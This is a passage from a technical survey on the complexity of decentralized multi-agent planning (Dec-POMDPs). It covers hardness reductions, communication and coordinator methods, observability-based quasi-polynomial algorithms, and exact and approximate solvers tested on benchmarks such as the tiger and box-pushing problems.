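The proof changes only how the two-agent tiling game divides up the state. *Agent Interactions in Decentralized Environments* (Allen, 2009) explains that the definition allows an agent's local state to include things the agent can't see. Allen therefore assigns agent 2's tile to agent 1's local state. The final comparison of the two tiles then depends only on agent 1's local state, so it counts as agent 1's own reward. The penalties for false echoes split in a similar way. The agents see and do exactly what they did before, so the game is just as hard.

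Allen and Zilberstein's other two results require each agent to see its entire local state, which rules out the possibility that this is an artifact of how the problem is set up.

The first of these concerns agents that interact only through events. For example, once rover 1 has cleared a track, rover 2 is more likely to succeed in driving along it. A dependency links an event in one agent's history to a set of the other agent's actions, whose outcomes change once the event has happened. Each event can happen at most once, and an agent that takes one of the affected actions learns whether the event has happened. The agents are otherwise separate, and their rewards are independent. These problems are also NEXP-complete.

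The proof uses events to copy information from one agent's local state to the other's. In the original game, the agents repeat their addresses at the rate of one bit per step. Here each bit takes four steps:

1. Agent 2 repeats its bit.
2. A dependency records that bit in agent 1's local state, while agent 1 repeats its own bit.
3. Another dependency records agent 1's bit in agent 2's local state.
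4. The automaton that compares the addresses, now visible only to agent 1, moves on.

If either agent gives a false bit, the penalty now appears in the other agent's reward. The team's total reward is the sum of both agents' rewards, so false echoes reduce it by as much as before. For the board with a trillion cells, the game takes 206 steps instead of 84. It needs 80 dependencies for the echoes and one more for each type of tile.

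Fewer dependencies can make the problem easier. Allen and Zilberstein prove that it is in NP when the number of dependencies grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of states. Their proof adds a yes/no flag for each dependency to the agents' local states. Ten flags multiply the number of local states by at most 1,024, but 80 could multiply it by about 10^24. But an agent may also need to remember when it learned of an event, because the timing can be evidence about what its partner is doing. Recording those times takes more space than flags, and the policy is then guaranteed to stay polynomial in size only if the number of dependencies is fixed.

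The other result covers agents that affect each other only by changing which actions are available. In Allen and Zilberstein's example, two people work separately but share one rowboat. Once one of them has rowed across the stream, the other can't. AnYuan Guo and Victor Lesser had already shown that planning with such restrictions is NP-hard, but nobody knew whether it was harder than that. Allen and Zilberstein proved that it is NEXP-complete.

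Here the environment copies the bits by limiting which actions are available. After agent 2 repeats a 1, for instance, the environment offers agent 1 only two actions: "repeat 0, and record that agent 2 repeated 1" and "repeat 1, and record that agent 2 repeated 1". Agent 1 can choose its own bit but must record agent 2's correctly. The rest of the tiling proof works as before.

These are all worst-case results. Allen and Zilberstein stress that specialized methods have solved interesting problems of both types in reasonable time, especially when dependencies are few.

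### Many interchangeable agents

Large teams pose a separate problem because the tables that describe a Dec-POMDP grow exponentially with the number of agents. Twelve agents with two actions each have 4,096 joint actions. If the agents are interchangeable, though, only the number taking each action matters. There are 495 ways for eight of the twelve agents to take action a while the other four take action b, and all of them have the same effect. A model that records only how many agents take each action needs 13 entries instead of 4,096.

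*The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (Karabulut and Braun, 2026) gives the conditions under which this is valid. The team must consist of groups whose members have the same possible actions and observations. Swapping the actions of two members of a group must not change the transition probabilities or rewards, and swapping their observations must not change the observation probabilities.

An earlier model, which Tanya Braun and colleagues published in 2022, counted both actions and observations in this way. The size of the model and the computation needed to evaluate a policy became polynomial in the number of agents, but the number of policies became much larger than in the original problem, because a policy in that model maps counts to counts. With two possible actions and two possible observations per agent, a group of 12 has 13 possible action counts and 13 possible observation counts.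 A two-step policy has to choose one action count at the start and another after each possible observation count, which gives 13^14 policies, or about 4 × 10^15. The original problem has only 8^12, about 7 × 10^10, because each agent has eight possible two-step policies.

Karabulut and Braun's remedy is to give each agent an ordinary local policy but have the planner decide only how many agents follow each one. There are 50,388 ways to distribute 12 agents over eight policies. For 1,000 agents there are about 2 × 10^17, compared with roughly 10^903 joint policies in the original problem. Interchangeable agents can still behave differently. If the two sample-collecting rovers were interchangeable, the best plan would still assign one to basalt and the other to clay.

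If the numbers of groups, actions, observations and steps are fixed, both the number of counted policies and the running time of Karabulut and Braun's planning algorithm are polynomial in the number of agents. The degree of the polynomial depends heavily on the horizon. In the example, it is 7 for two steps and 127 for three, since each agent then has 128 possible policies. Karabulut and Braun note that counting policies helps only when teams are large enough, and that the remaining exponent can still be large. Their method also can't remove the difficulty of long horizons, which is already present with two agents.

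### Problem classes and their complexity

The complexity classes below assume the usual cap on the horizon. "Independent dynamics" means that both transitions and observations are independent.

| Problem class | Restriction | Complexity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-POMDP | At least two agents | NEXP-complete | Bernstein and colleagues |
| Dec-MDP | At least two agents | NEXP-complete | The 2002 version of the same paper, cited by Garrido-Merchán |
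| Dec-MDP | Independent dynamics and rewards | P-complete | Allen and Zilberstein |
| Dec-MDP | Independent dynamics, shared reward | NP-complete | Goldman and Zilberstein |
| Dec-MDP | Independent dynamics, one goal state, equal costs | P-complete, if the cheapest routes are also the most reliable | Goldman and Zilberstein |
| Dec-MDP | Independent dynamics, several goal states, equal costs, no gain from switching goals | P-complete, under the same condition on routes | Goldman and Zilberstein |
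| Dec-MDP | Goal states only | NEXP-complete | Goldman and Zilberstein |
| Dec-POMDP | Independent dynamics | PSPACE-complete | Argument above; open in 2004 |
| ND-POMDP | Independent apart from a shared process that no agent affects | NEXP-complete | *Introduction 2 DecPOMDP*; argument above |
| Dec-MDP | Independent rewards only | NEXP-complete | Allen and Zilberstein |
| Dec-MDP | Independent rewards, interaction only through events | NEXP-complete | Allen and Zilberstein |
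| Dec-MDP | The same, with a logarithmic number of dependencies | In NP, if yes/no flags are enough memory | Allen and Zilberstein |
| Dec-MDP | Independent rewards, interaction only through available actions | NEXP-complete | Allen and Zilberstein |
| Dec-POMDP | Groups of interchangeable agents; groups, actions, observations and horizon fixed | Polynomial in the number of agents | Karabulut and Braun |

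## How much does shared information help?

So far, the agents have been able to exchange observations only through actions that change what a partner sees. Many real teams can talk at least some of the time. Free and instant communication removes the difficulty specific to teams, but late or partial sharing removes only some of it.

### Sharing everything at once

Suppose every agent receives every other agent's observations immediately and with no reward penalty. The agents then have the same history and can act as a single agent, so a Dec-POMDP becomes a POMDP and a Dec-MDP becomes an MDP. With the usual cap on the horizon, the complexity falls from NEXP-complete to PSPACE-complete for the Dec-POMDP and to P-complete for the Dec-MDP.

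Sharing also raises the reward. In the tiger problem with three steps, the best plan always starts with both agents listening twice. Their best action at the last step depends on what they share.

| What the agents share | Last step of the best plan | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Each opens a door if its own two sounds agreed, otherwise listens | 5.2 |
| Each sound, one step late | Both open a door if the first two sounds agreed, otherwise listen | 8.8 |
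| Each sound, immediately | Both open a door unless the four sounds split evenly | 13.0 |

In the middle row, each agent has also heard a second sound that its partner doesn't know about yet. Under the best plan, the agents ignore this second sound, because acting on it could lead them to open different doors.

### A coordinator who knows only what everyone knows

*Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) gives a general method for planning when agents share only some of their information. The method divides what each agent knows into common information, which every agent has, and private information. The planner then imagines a coordinator who sees only the common information.

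1. At each step, the coordinator gives each agent a prescription, which is a table that lists an action for every piece of private information the agent might have.
2. Each agent looks up its own private information in its table and takes the action it finds there.
3. The environment moves to a new state, the agents receive observations, and some of what they know becomes common information under a fixed protocol.
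4. The coordinator uses the new common information to update a belief, which gives a probability for each combination of the state and the agents' private information.

The coordinator is a single agent in a POMDP whose actions are prescriptions. If π is its belief and γ₁ and γ₂ are the tables for two agents, the planner can work backwards with

V_t(π) = max over γ₁, γ₂ of E[ R + V_{t+1}(π') | π, γ₁, γ₂ ],

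where π' is the updated belief. The team doesn't need an actual coordinator, because every agent has the common information and can do the same calculation. Agent 1 can't predict agent 2's action, but it knows exactly which table agent 2 is using.

A one-step example shows what the method saves. Both agents see a coin toss, and then each receives a private random bit. On heads, they play the bit game from earlier, in which their answers must differ if both bits are 1 and match otherwise. On tails, their answers must differ exactly when their bits differ. Each agent can face four combinations of coin and bit, so it has 2^4 = 16 possible rules, and the team has 256 pairs of rules. The coordinator sees the coin and solves heads and tails separately. In each case an agent's rule depends only on its bit, which leaves four rules per agent and 16 pairs to check, for a total of 32. The best pair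 wins three quarters of the time on heads and every time on tails, where each agent repeats its bit.

The reduction in search grows quickly with the amount of common information. If the agents saw ten coins instead of one, there would be 2^4096 pairs of rules, but the coordinator would have to check only 16,384 pairs of tables.

Over several steps, the coordinator has to remember its earlier tables. Suppose both agents can see each other's actions in the tiger problem. If agent 1's table was "open right after hearing left, listen after hearing right" and agent 1 listens, everyone can infer that it heard the tiger on the right. If its table was "listen whatever you hear", the same action reveals nothing about what it heard. When the protocol shares observations, the coordinator's belief often doesn't depend on the earlier tables.

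Nayyar and colleagues point out that planning one agent at a time can't produce the same simplification. If agent 2's policy uses the whole common history, agent 1 may need that history to predict agent 2, even though both could switch to the coordinator's belief together and do no worse. The method also requires that the agents never forget common information, because the coordinator could then no longer update its belief this way.

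### The cost moves into the tables

The coordinator's problem looks like an ordinary POMDP, but it can have an enormous number of actions. An agent with |A| actions and P possible pieces of private information has |A|^P possible tables. Malikopoulos likewise notes that the coordinator has to optimize over functions instead of decisions.

Suppose the agents exchange everything they know every K steps. Just before an exchange, each agent may hold K private observations, so it has |O|^K possible private histories and |A|^(|O|^K) possible tables assigning an action to each history. The number of tables is therefore doubly exponential in K. In the tiger problem, with three actions and two sounds, the numbers are as follows.

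| Steps between exchanges | Private histories per agent | Pairs of tables |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 81 |
| 2 | 4 | 6,561 |
| 3 | 8 | 43 million |
| 4 | 16 | 2 × 10^15 |
| 5 | 32 | 3 × 10^30 |

These are the choices at a single step for a single belief. An earlier method from 1997 selected all the tables up to the next exchange together, which means about 2 × 10^13 combinations for K = 3. A constant delay of K steps requires a similar amount of computation, since each agent always holds its latest K observations privately.

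If K is at least as large as the horizon, the agents never exchange anything in time to use it, and the problem is as hard as any Dec-POMDP. If K is a fixed number, the problem is PSPACE-complete under the usual cap on the horizon. Each table then has polynomial length, so a computer can explore the coordinator's tree of possible futures one branch at a time, as it would for a single agent. Choosing what to do at a single step can still be difficult, because with many possible observations it is a team decision problem of the kind that encodes graph colouring.

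Liu and Zhang (2023) prove in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* that if the agents forget nothing, the number of possible common histories at step h times the number of possible combinations of private histories is at least (|O||A|)^(h−1). Here |O| and |A| are the numbers of joint observations and joint actions. Sharing more information moves history from the private side to the common side without reducing this product. It still helps, because the number of tables grows exponentially with the number of private histories, while each common history only adds one more case to consider.

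### A human who knows the goal and a robot that doesn't

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, applied the coordinator method to AI alignment. It models a robot that has to learn what a person wants while helping them. Both see the state and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the person knows.

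Here the coordinator gives the person a table that maps each value of θ to an action. The robot has no private information, so its prescription is just an action. The coordinator's state is the pair (s, θ), but its belief only has to cover θ because everybody can see s. This reduces the two-agent problem to a POMDP with |S| · |Θ| states, where |Θ| is the number of possible values of θ. The reduction works so well because the person's private information never grows.

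In one of the paper's examples, the person makes two items, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. Suppose θ is 0.52. A person who thinks only about the first step makes two paperclips. If the robot expects people to act like this, it learns only that θ is above one half, so it makes 90 paperclips, for a total value of about 47.8. Under a better joint policy, people with nearly even preferences make one of each. The robot responds with 50 of each, for a total of 51. The person loses 0.04 on the first step but gives the robot more useful information.

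The reduction makes the number of possible tables grow exponentially with the number of values θ can take. If the person has three actions and θ has ten possible values, there are 3^10 = 59,049 tables for the person alone. In 2018 Dhruv Malik and colleagues removed this exponential factor. Because the person knows everything the robot knows, the person can work out the best action for each θ separately. The optimal plans in both papers still depend on the person following the agreed policy, and a robot that relies on this will draw the wrong conclusions from somebody who doesn't.

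Much of the simplification is lost if the person and the robot see different parts of the state. Both then collect private observations, and their tables have to cover whole histories. Even if θ has only one possible value, so that the robot knows the reward, the problem is an ordinary two-agent Dec-POMDP, which makes the general case NEXP-complete. More of the simplification remains if the person sees only part of the state but the robot sees all of it, along with everything the person sees. θ is then still the person's only private information, and the robot has to remember only the current state and the common information.

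### When old observations stop mattering

Even a team that shares everything has to solve a POMDP, and its common history grows at every step. Finding a policy within a fixed error of the best one is PSPACE-hard for POMDPs in general. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) showed that the problem becomes much easier if the observations are informative enough.

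Their condition is called observability. A POMDP is γ-observable if, for any two beliefs b and b' about the state,

Σ_o |P(o | b) − P(o | b')| ≥ γ · Σ_s |b(s) − b'(s)|.

In words, very different beliefs must lead to noticeably different predictions about the next observation. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has γ = 1/2. For an agent that listens for the tiger, γ is 0.7.

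To see why this allows an agent to forget, imagine two observers. One knows the whole history, while the other started from a uniform belief some steps ago and has seen only the actions and observations since then. Observability guarantees that if their beliefs are far apart, their predictions of new observations differ noticeably. The first observer's predictions have the correct probabilities, so on average the new observations move the second observer's belief toward the first's.

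Golowich and colleagues prove that the expected distance between the two beliefs after t steps is at most (1 − γ^4)^t · |S|. With two states and γ = 0.7, this bound is below 0.001 after 30 steps. The proof needs no assumption about how the state changes, whereas some earlier results required every action to mix the states.

The guarantee applies only to the average. Suppose an agent has forgotten one early "left" but has since heard five more "lefts" than "rights". Its belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.9998, compared with 0.99997 if it had remembered. Forgetting would matter if the later sounds were evenly split, because the belief would be 0.5 instead of 0.85. But ten sounds split evenly less than one percent of the time.

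A planner can therefore use policies that depend only on a recent window of observations and actions. The running time is

H · (|O||A|)^(C · log(|S|H/ε) / γ^4),

where H is the horizon, ε is the allowed loss and C is a constant. For fixed γ this is quasi-polynomial.

γ can be zero even when every pair of states looks different. Suppose a sensor always shows 0 in a low state, always shows 1 in a high state, and shows either with equal probability in a middle state. An agent certain of the middle state makes the same predictions about the sensor as one that thinks low and high are equally likely, so γ is zero. Golowich and colleagues found that planning is still hard if the only requirement is that every pair of states looks different.

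Their two lower bounds assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI and Anthropic refuted in October 2026, so both are now unproved. The first ruled out running times of N^o(log(N/ε)/γ), where N is the product of the numbers of states, actions, observations and steps. The second ruled out time 2^((N/ε)^c), for some constant c, when only pairs of states look different. A weaker conjecture about 3-SAT could restore the second bound with a smaller c. The algorithm doesn't depend on the hypothesis.

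### Guessing the state correctly some of the time

*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, November 2026) showed that a weaker condition, ρ-decodability, is enough. A POMDP is ρ-decodable if some rule, possibly randomized, guesses the state correctly from the current observation alone with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is.

The sensor with three states satisfies this condition with ρ = 1/2. After a 0, the rule picks low or middle with equal probability, and after a 1, it does the same with high and middle. Every POMDP is decodable for some ρ, since a blind guess is right with probability 1/|S|, so the strength of the condition depends on how large ρ is. ρ can't exceed |O|/|S|, so ρ = 1/2 allows at most twice as many states as observations.

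For any ρ-decodable POMDP, the algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best in time

poly(input size) · (C₁|A||O||S|H/ε)^(C₂ · log(C₃H/ε) / ρ),

with constants C₁, C₂ and C₃. It adds a guess to each observation. Over a window of roughly log(1/δ)/ρ steps, at least one guess is correct with probability 1 − δ. If the planner knew which guess was the latest correct one, it could discard everything before it. It doesn't know, so it keeps a probability for each possible time. These few numbers summarize all the older history, which means that the method works even if old observations never stop mattering.

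Dobson and colleagues prove that γ-observability implies decodability with ρ at least a constant times γ². They also show that linear programming can find the best ρ in polynomial time, whereas finding the best γ is NP-hard. Their lower bound comes from Golowich and colleagues and also assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

The algorithm is still far from practical. With two states, three actions, two observations, 100 steps, ρ = 0.85 and ε = 0.1, the window has 31 steps, and there are about 12^31 possible windows, or more than 10^33. The result is also for a single agent, so it applies to a team only if the members share everything.

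Programs that learn by trial and error already rely on short windows of recent observations. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) trained simulated walking bodies using their last three camera images. Some learned directly from rewards, and others imitated an expert that could see the true state. Imitation performed worse relative to learning from rewards as the researchers added noise to the motors, which is consistent with their analysis that random motion makes the state harder to recover from images. Predictions of the state also had a persistent error, especially early on, so a few images may not be enough to identify it exactly.

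### Teams that share with a delay

Liu and Zhang combined observability with the coordinator method. Their observability condition applies to the joint observations, so each agent's own observations may be much less informative. The planner keeps only a recent window of the common information and works backwards, choosing a table for each agent at every step.

Observability and information sharing together make it possible to find an approximate agent-by-agent optimum in quasi-polynomial time for several standard kinds of sharing, including sharing with a one-step delay. With only one of the two, finding even an approximate agent-by-agent optimum is PSPACE-hard in general.

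A policy close to the best joint policy is harder to find, because the planner has to solve a team decision problem at every step. That is NP-hard in general, but Liu and Zhang show that each of the following conditions makes it easy:

- Only one agent at a time affects the state, and the reward is a sum of terms that each depend on the state and one agent's action.
- The agents can be put in order so that each one's private information includes that of the agent before it.
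- The state, transitions, observations and rewards split into separate parts for each agent, and so does the common information.

For a one-step delay, Liu and Zhang's quasi-polynomial guarantee requires the problem to split in this way. But if each agent has only a few possible observations, the planner can try every pair of tables, of which the tiger problem has 81. Liu and Zhang's hardness results don't rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

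### Deciding what to share

All these models fix the sharing protocol in advance. *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (Liu, You and Zhang, 2026) instead lets the agents choose what to share at each step, and the team maximizes its reward minus the communication cost. The planning result needs several assumptions, and dropping any of them can make the problem intractable.

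| Assumption | Hardness without it |
|---|---|
| The joint observations are γ-observable | PSPACE-hard, even if the agents share everything |
| Before any extra messages, each agent knows what was known to every agent that influences it | PSPACE-hard |
| Agents decide what to share using only common information | NP-hard |
| Agents don't share or use past actions that had no effect on the state | NP-hard |
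| Leaving out any one agent, the others' joint observations still distinguish any two beliefs | PSPACE-hard |
| The planner can solve each one-step team problem in polynomial time | NP-hard, even for one step |

The second row is the partially nested arrangement that made linear rules optimal for Gaussian teams. Control theorists also call it quasi-classical. In the third row, choosing when to speak is itself a team decision problem, even though agents can still send private information. If an agent speaks only after hearing "left", for example, its silence means "right".

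Under these assumptions, the running time is the number of compressed common histories multiplied by a polynomial in the numbers of states, joint actions, private histories and steps. For any fixed ε, the running time is quasi-polynomial for several standard sharing protocols, some of which need further conditions on the transitions, observations or rewards. Again, the hardness results don't depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

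Liu and colleagues also tested a learning version on the tiger problem and on a small grid, with rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agents always learned each other's observations one step late and could give up some reward to learn more. In the tiger problem with ten steps, they averaged 3.31 without extra messages, 3.69 after deducting a small penalty for messages, and 3.87 when they shared everything without penalty.

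On the grid, more sharing did not always help. Over ten steps, the agents averaged 0.73 without extra messages, 1.03 when each message carried a small penalty (after subtracting the penalties), and only 0.15 with complete sharing and no penalty. Extra information can't lower the best achievable total, because agents can ignore it, so the learning algorithm must have missed much better policies under complete sharing. This may be because complete sharing gives it many more common histories to learn about.

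## How do planning programs solve problems that are intractable in the worst case?

The box-pushing problem has about 7 × 10^187 joint policies at horizon 4, and a program from 2023 finds the best one in ten seconds. The same program takes 13 minutes to solve the tiger problem at horizon 12, where the number of joint policies has more than 3,900 digits. It is this fast because it rules out huge groups of policies without evaluating them. Other programs treat the team as a single imaginary agent, or stop at a plan that no agent can improve alone, even if it isn't the best one.

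### Exact search under an optimistic bound

Multi-agent A∗, which Daniel Szer and colleagues introduced in 2005, builds a joint policy piece by piece. A partial policy fixes the agents' actions for some histories and leaves the rest open. For each partial policy, the program computes a bound that is at least as high as the value of every complete policy that extends it. The program always extends the partial policy with the highest bound. Once it finds a complete policy whose value is at least as high as every remaining bound, that policy is optimal.

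The bounds come from assuming that the agents can communicate. Suppose a plan for the three-step tiger problem begins with both agents opening the left door. That step earns −15 on average and puts the tiger behind a random door again. Even if the agents could share every sound from then on, they would earn at most 10.8 over the last two steps, so no plan with this beginning earns more than −4.2 on average. The version of the algorithm in *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Dec-POMDPs* (2014) can discard a beginning as soon as it has found a complete plan worth more than that beginning's bound. If it had already found a plan worth 5.2, it would rule out all 531,441 plans that begin this way.

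A bound that is too generous rules out very little. For the three-step problem as a whole, immediate sharing gives a bound of 13.0, although the best plan earns only 5.2. Koops, Jansen and colleagues, in *Recursive Small-Step Multi-Agent A∗ for Dec-POMDPs* (2023), tighten the bound by letting the agents share their observations only once, after an early step d. The bound is then

(expected reward up to step d) + Σ_h Pr(h) · V(b_h, T − d),

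where h runs over the joint histories at step d, b_h is the belief that h leads to, and V is the best value the team can achieve from there without further sharing. Finding V means solving a shorter Dec-POMDP, so the program calls itself. It can stop each inner search after 200 partial policies and use the highest bound still on the list, which is less tight but still optimistic.

The older versions chose the actions for every history at a time step together. In the tiger problem, each of the two agents has 16 possible histories after four sounds, so a partial policy could have 3^32 extensions at that step, or about 2 × 10^15. Koops and colleagues choose the action for one history at a time. Each partial policy then has only three extensions, but a complete policy for horizon 12 requires 8,190 choices.

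The program also merges histories that provably require the same action. For instance, if both agents have only listened, the histories "left, right" and "right, left" are interchangeable. At horizon 7, the program takes two seconds with merging and runs out of memory without it.

If the program finishes, its answer is guaranteed to be optimal. In the worst case it still takes doubly exponential time, because loose bounds and histories that can't be merged leave it with nearly the whole tree to search. It solved the tiger problem up to horizon 12, double the previous record of 6. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, March 2026) still calls this algorithm the state of the art for exact solutions, and extends it to teams whose communication links come and go at random.

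### Longer horizons, with a bound on the shortfall

To solve longer problems, Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024) gave up the guarantee of optimality in *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A∗*. Their program limits how many partial policies it extends at each step, and its policies depend on at most the last three observations. A companion program computes an upper bound on the best possible value by assuming that the agents learn the true state every few steps. The difference between this bound and a policy's value is the most that the policy can fall short of the optimum.

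| Benchmark | States | Longest horizon solved exactly | Longer horizon | Best value found | Upper bound | Largest possible shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 2 | 12 | 100 | 170.9 | 206.4 | 17% |
| Meeting on a 2 × 2 grid | 16 | 7 | 50 | 40.5 | 47.2 | 14% |
| Box pushing | 100 | 5 | 100 | 2,433.5 | 2,453.4 | 0.8% |
| Mars rovers | 256 | 9 | 100 | 253.9 | 265.7 | 4% |

The program needed about two minutes for the tiger plan and seven for the box-pushing plan. The other two values come from other methods. On the grid, each robot senses only which column it is in. Exact solvers had solved this problem for only seven steps, although it has just 16 states.

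The tiger results contain a pattern that the programs don't use. From horizon 6 to horizon 12, the best value is always 5.19 higher than the best value for a horizon three steps shorter, and 5.19 is the value of the best three-step plan. After that plan, the tiger is still equally likely to be behind either door, so the agents can ignore what they have heard and start again. For 50 steps, they could follow the three-step plan 15 times and then the best five-step plan, which would earn 15 × 5.19 + 7.03 = 84.9. The best 50-step plan that Koops and colleagues list, from their own program or earlier ones, earns 81.0. They knew that remembering four observations allows better plans, but their program could not search the larger space of such plans effectively.

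### Treating the team as one agent

A planner can also use the exact translation described earlier to turn a Dec-POMDP into a single-agent MDP whose states are occupancy states (probability distributions over states and joint histories). At each step the single agent chooses a joint decision rule, which gives every team member an action for each of its histories.

Jilles Dibangoye and colleagues built a solver on this idea in 2016. For any fixed plan for the remaining steps, the expected reward is a weighted sum of the probabilities in the occupancy state. The best achievable value is the highest of these sums. A plan worked out for one occupancy state therefore gives a lower bound on the best value for all the others, and the solver can reuse it. The solver also maintains an upper bound and stops when the two bounds differ by at most ε.

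In principle this guarantees a plan within ε of the best. With ε = 0.01, the solver reached horizon 10 on box pushing, the Mars rovers and a 3 × 3 grid, further than the exact A∗ program of 2023. However, Koops and colleagues later found policies whose values exceed some of its published upper bounds, so those bounds must be wrong. They could not rerun the solver because no implementation was available.

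The exponential growth appears in two places. An occupancy state has one entry for each combination of a state and a pair of histories, so in the tiger problem it has 512 entries after four sounds and about eight million after eleven. Choosing a joint decision rule is also a team decision problem, with 3^32 possible rules after four sounds.

*Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (Peralez, Delage and colleagues, 2024) reduces the second difficulty by letting the planner choose one agent's rule at a time. The agents still act simultaneously when they carry out the plan. If the planner holds fixed the weights for everything that follows, it can choose agent 1's action for each history separately. With 16 histories and three actions, that takes 48 evaluations. The method preserves optimality and makes each such update polynomial instead of doubly exponential, but planning takes more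 steps. A learning algorithm based on it outperformed the 2016 solver on standard benchmarks. However, the occupancy states still grow exponentially with the horizon, and the number of weighted sums the planner has to keep can grow even faster.

### Improving one agent at a time

In 2003 Ranjit Nair and colleagues applied alternating best response, the agent-by-agent planning described earlier, to Dec-POMDPs. The method guarantees only an agent-by-agent optimum, which may be far from the best joint policy.

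With its partners' policies fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary POMDP. The POMDP's hidden state includes whatever the partners currently remember, so many programs represent each policy as a finite-state controller, a machine with a limited number of memory states. The exponential computation time now comes from the single-agent problem, which is PSPACE-complete, and from the controllers, which may have to be very large to represent good policies.

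A team from the UK Atomic Energy Authority and the Oxford Robotics Institute greatly reduced the computation needed for the single-agent step in one class of problems. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (You, Schutz and colleagues, 2026) assumes that only the starting state is uncertain, and that this state and the agents' actions determine every later state and observation. The team proves that each agent's best-reply problem is then deterministic in the same sense. As the agent acts, it can only rule out possible starting states, and a specialized solver makes use of this.

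In the largest test, two agents cross a network of 25 junctions where 14 of the roads may be blocked. An agent learns whether a road is open by reaching one end of it or by watching the other agent's movements. The problem has more than ten million states. The program found a plan with a value of 873 in 28 minutes, while a general method of the same family took 69 minutes to find one with a value of 531. An older version of multi-agent A∗ ran out of memory at horizon 10 on a network with only 2,600 states.

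Yang You and colleagues give no upper bounds on the value of the best plan. But reaching both goals is worth 1,000 before travel costs and discounting, so the plan worth 873 is at most 13 percent below the best. On the smallest network, their program averaged 912.7 and another method averaged 918.4, so their program does not always find the best plan.

The starting point often determines which agent-by-agent optimum the program reaches. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2026) illustrates this with a one-step game. The team receives 2 if both agents choose A, 6 if both choose B, and −10 if they differ. If agent 2 starts by choosing A with probability 0.9, agent 1's best reply is A, and the team ends up with 2.

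The remedy is to make the agents risk-seeking at first. Agent 1 maximizes (1/λ) log E[e^(λ · reward)] instead of the average reward, and this gives extra weight to high rewards. With λ = 1, choosing A scores 1.9 and choosing B scores 3.7, so agent 1 switches to B and agent 2 follows. The program gradually lowers λ to zero, which restores the ordinary objective. It also changes each policy only part of the way at each update, so that the agents don't stop exploring alternatives too early.

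Without these two changes, the agents in the 100-step tiger problem always listened, for a total reward of −200. With both changes, they earned 120 with two memory states per agent and 152 with four. The best known plan earns 171. For a fixed number of memory states, the running time is polynomial in the size of the tables, but the guarantee is weaker than the original method's, since it ensures only that no agent can gain by changing its rule at a single step.

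### Training with full information

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, programs learn policies from simulated experience instead of calculating them from the model's tables. The usual method is centralized training for decentralized execution. Each agent has a neural network that receives only that agent's observations. During training, a separate network called the critic may receive the true state and all the agents' observations and actions. It estimates the team's future reward, and the training program uses these estimates to adjust the agents' networks. The critic is not needed after training, so the agents can act separately.

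A well-informed critic makes the estimates more accurate, but it doesn't remove bad local optima. In the game with payoffs 2, 6 and −10, let p and q be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 choose A. The expected payoff changes at a rate of 28q − 16 as p increases, and at a rate of 28p − 16 as q increases. A perfect critic would give exactly these slopes. If both probabilities start above 4/7, a program that follows the slopes pushes both towards 1, and the team gets 2 instead of 6. Training with real networks adds other sources of error, such as limited experience and networks too small to represent the best policy.

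Peralez and colleagues also use the phrase "centralized training" for the occupancy-state methods, which guarantee near-optimal solutions. This guarantee comes from the bounds and the systematic search, not from the extra information.

Yang You and colleagues compared their planner with two learning methods, each trained on 10,000 simulated runs. On the largest network, the planner scored 873, compared with 456 for agents that learned independently and 253 for MAPPO, a widely used method with a shared critic. However, the planner had the exact model and the learners did not. Most MAPPO runs completed the task, but by longer routes.

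### Why the theorems still hold

Bernstein and colleagues' theorem implies that every exact program takes more than polynomial time on some sequence of increasingly large problems. A program can solve every problem on a finite list of benchmarks without contradicting the theorem. Only the horizon grows in the tiger results, while the hardness proof needs larger tables to describe larger boards.

The benchmarks also have helpful structure. *A∗ Algorithms for Dec-POMDPs* (Koops, 2024) describes nine standard ones, all with two agents and at most 2,025 states. Four have independent transitions and observations, and three of those are also Dec-MDPs, so they belong to a class that is only NP-complete. Some of the most impressive horizons were reached on one of these three, a problem about recycling robots. The 2023 program solved it exactly for 1,500 steps in under two minutes, because merging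 leaves only a constant number of distinct histories at each step. In a firefighting benchmark with three houses, the best value is the same for 6 steps as for 1,000, because the agents can put the fires out and nothing happens afterwards.

Large problems can also be easy if the agents hardly need to remember anything, unlike in the tiling game, where each agent has to remember a complete address. Sinha and colleagues found that agents who react only to their latest observation earn 2,229 on the 100-step box-pushing problem, which is 92 percent of the best known value. On the Mars problem, such agents earn 252.6, more than either of the two established planners in the study's comparison. But they lose 123 in the tiger problem, even though it has only two states.

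The deterministic problems are also easier than their millions of states suggest. Once a deterministic joint policy is fixed, each starting state leads to exactly one run, so at any step an agent can have at most as many different histories as there are starting states, which is 16,384 in the largest network problem. A computer can guess actions for only those histories and simulate every run in time polynomial in the size of the tables. With the usual cap on the horizon, this puts the threshold question in NP. The question is NP-complete because the starting state can contain the two vertices of the colouring game.

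### What would show that typical problems are easy

"Typical" has no meaning until someone specifies where the problems come from. One kind of evidence that typical problems are easy would be a theorem that an algorithm runs in polynomial time on average over a realistic distribution of problems. Another would be a proof that a restricted class is easy, together with a check that real problems belong to it. The quasi-polynomial algorithm of Dobson and colleagues comes close to the second kind, since a computer can easily test their condition, but it covers a team only if the members share everything.

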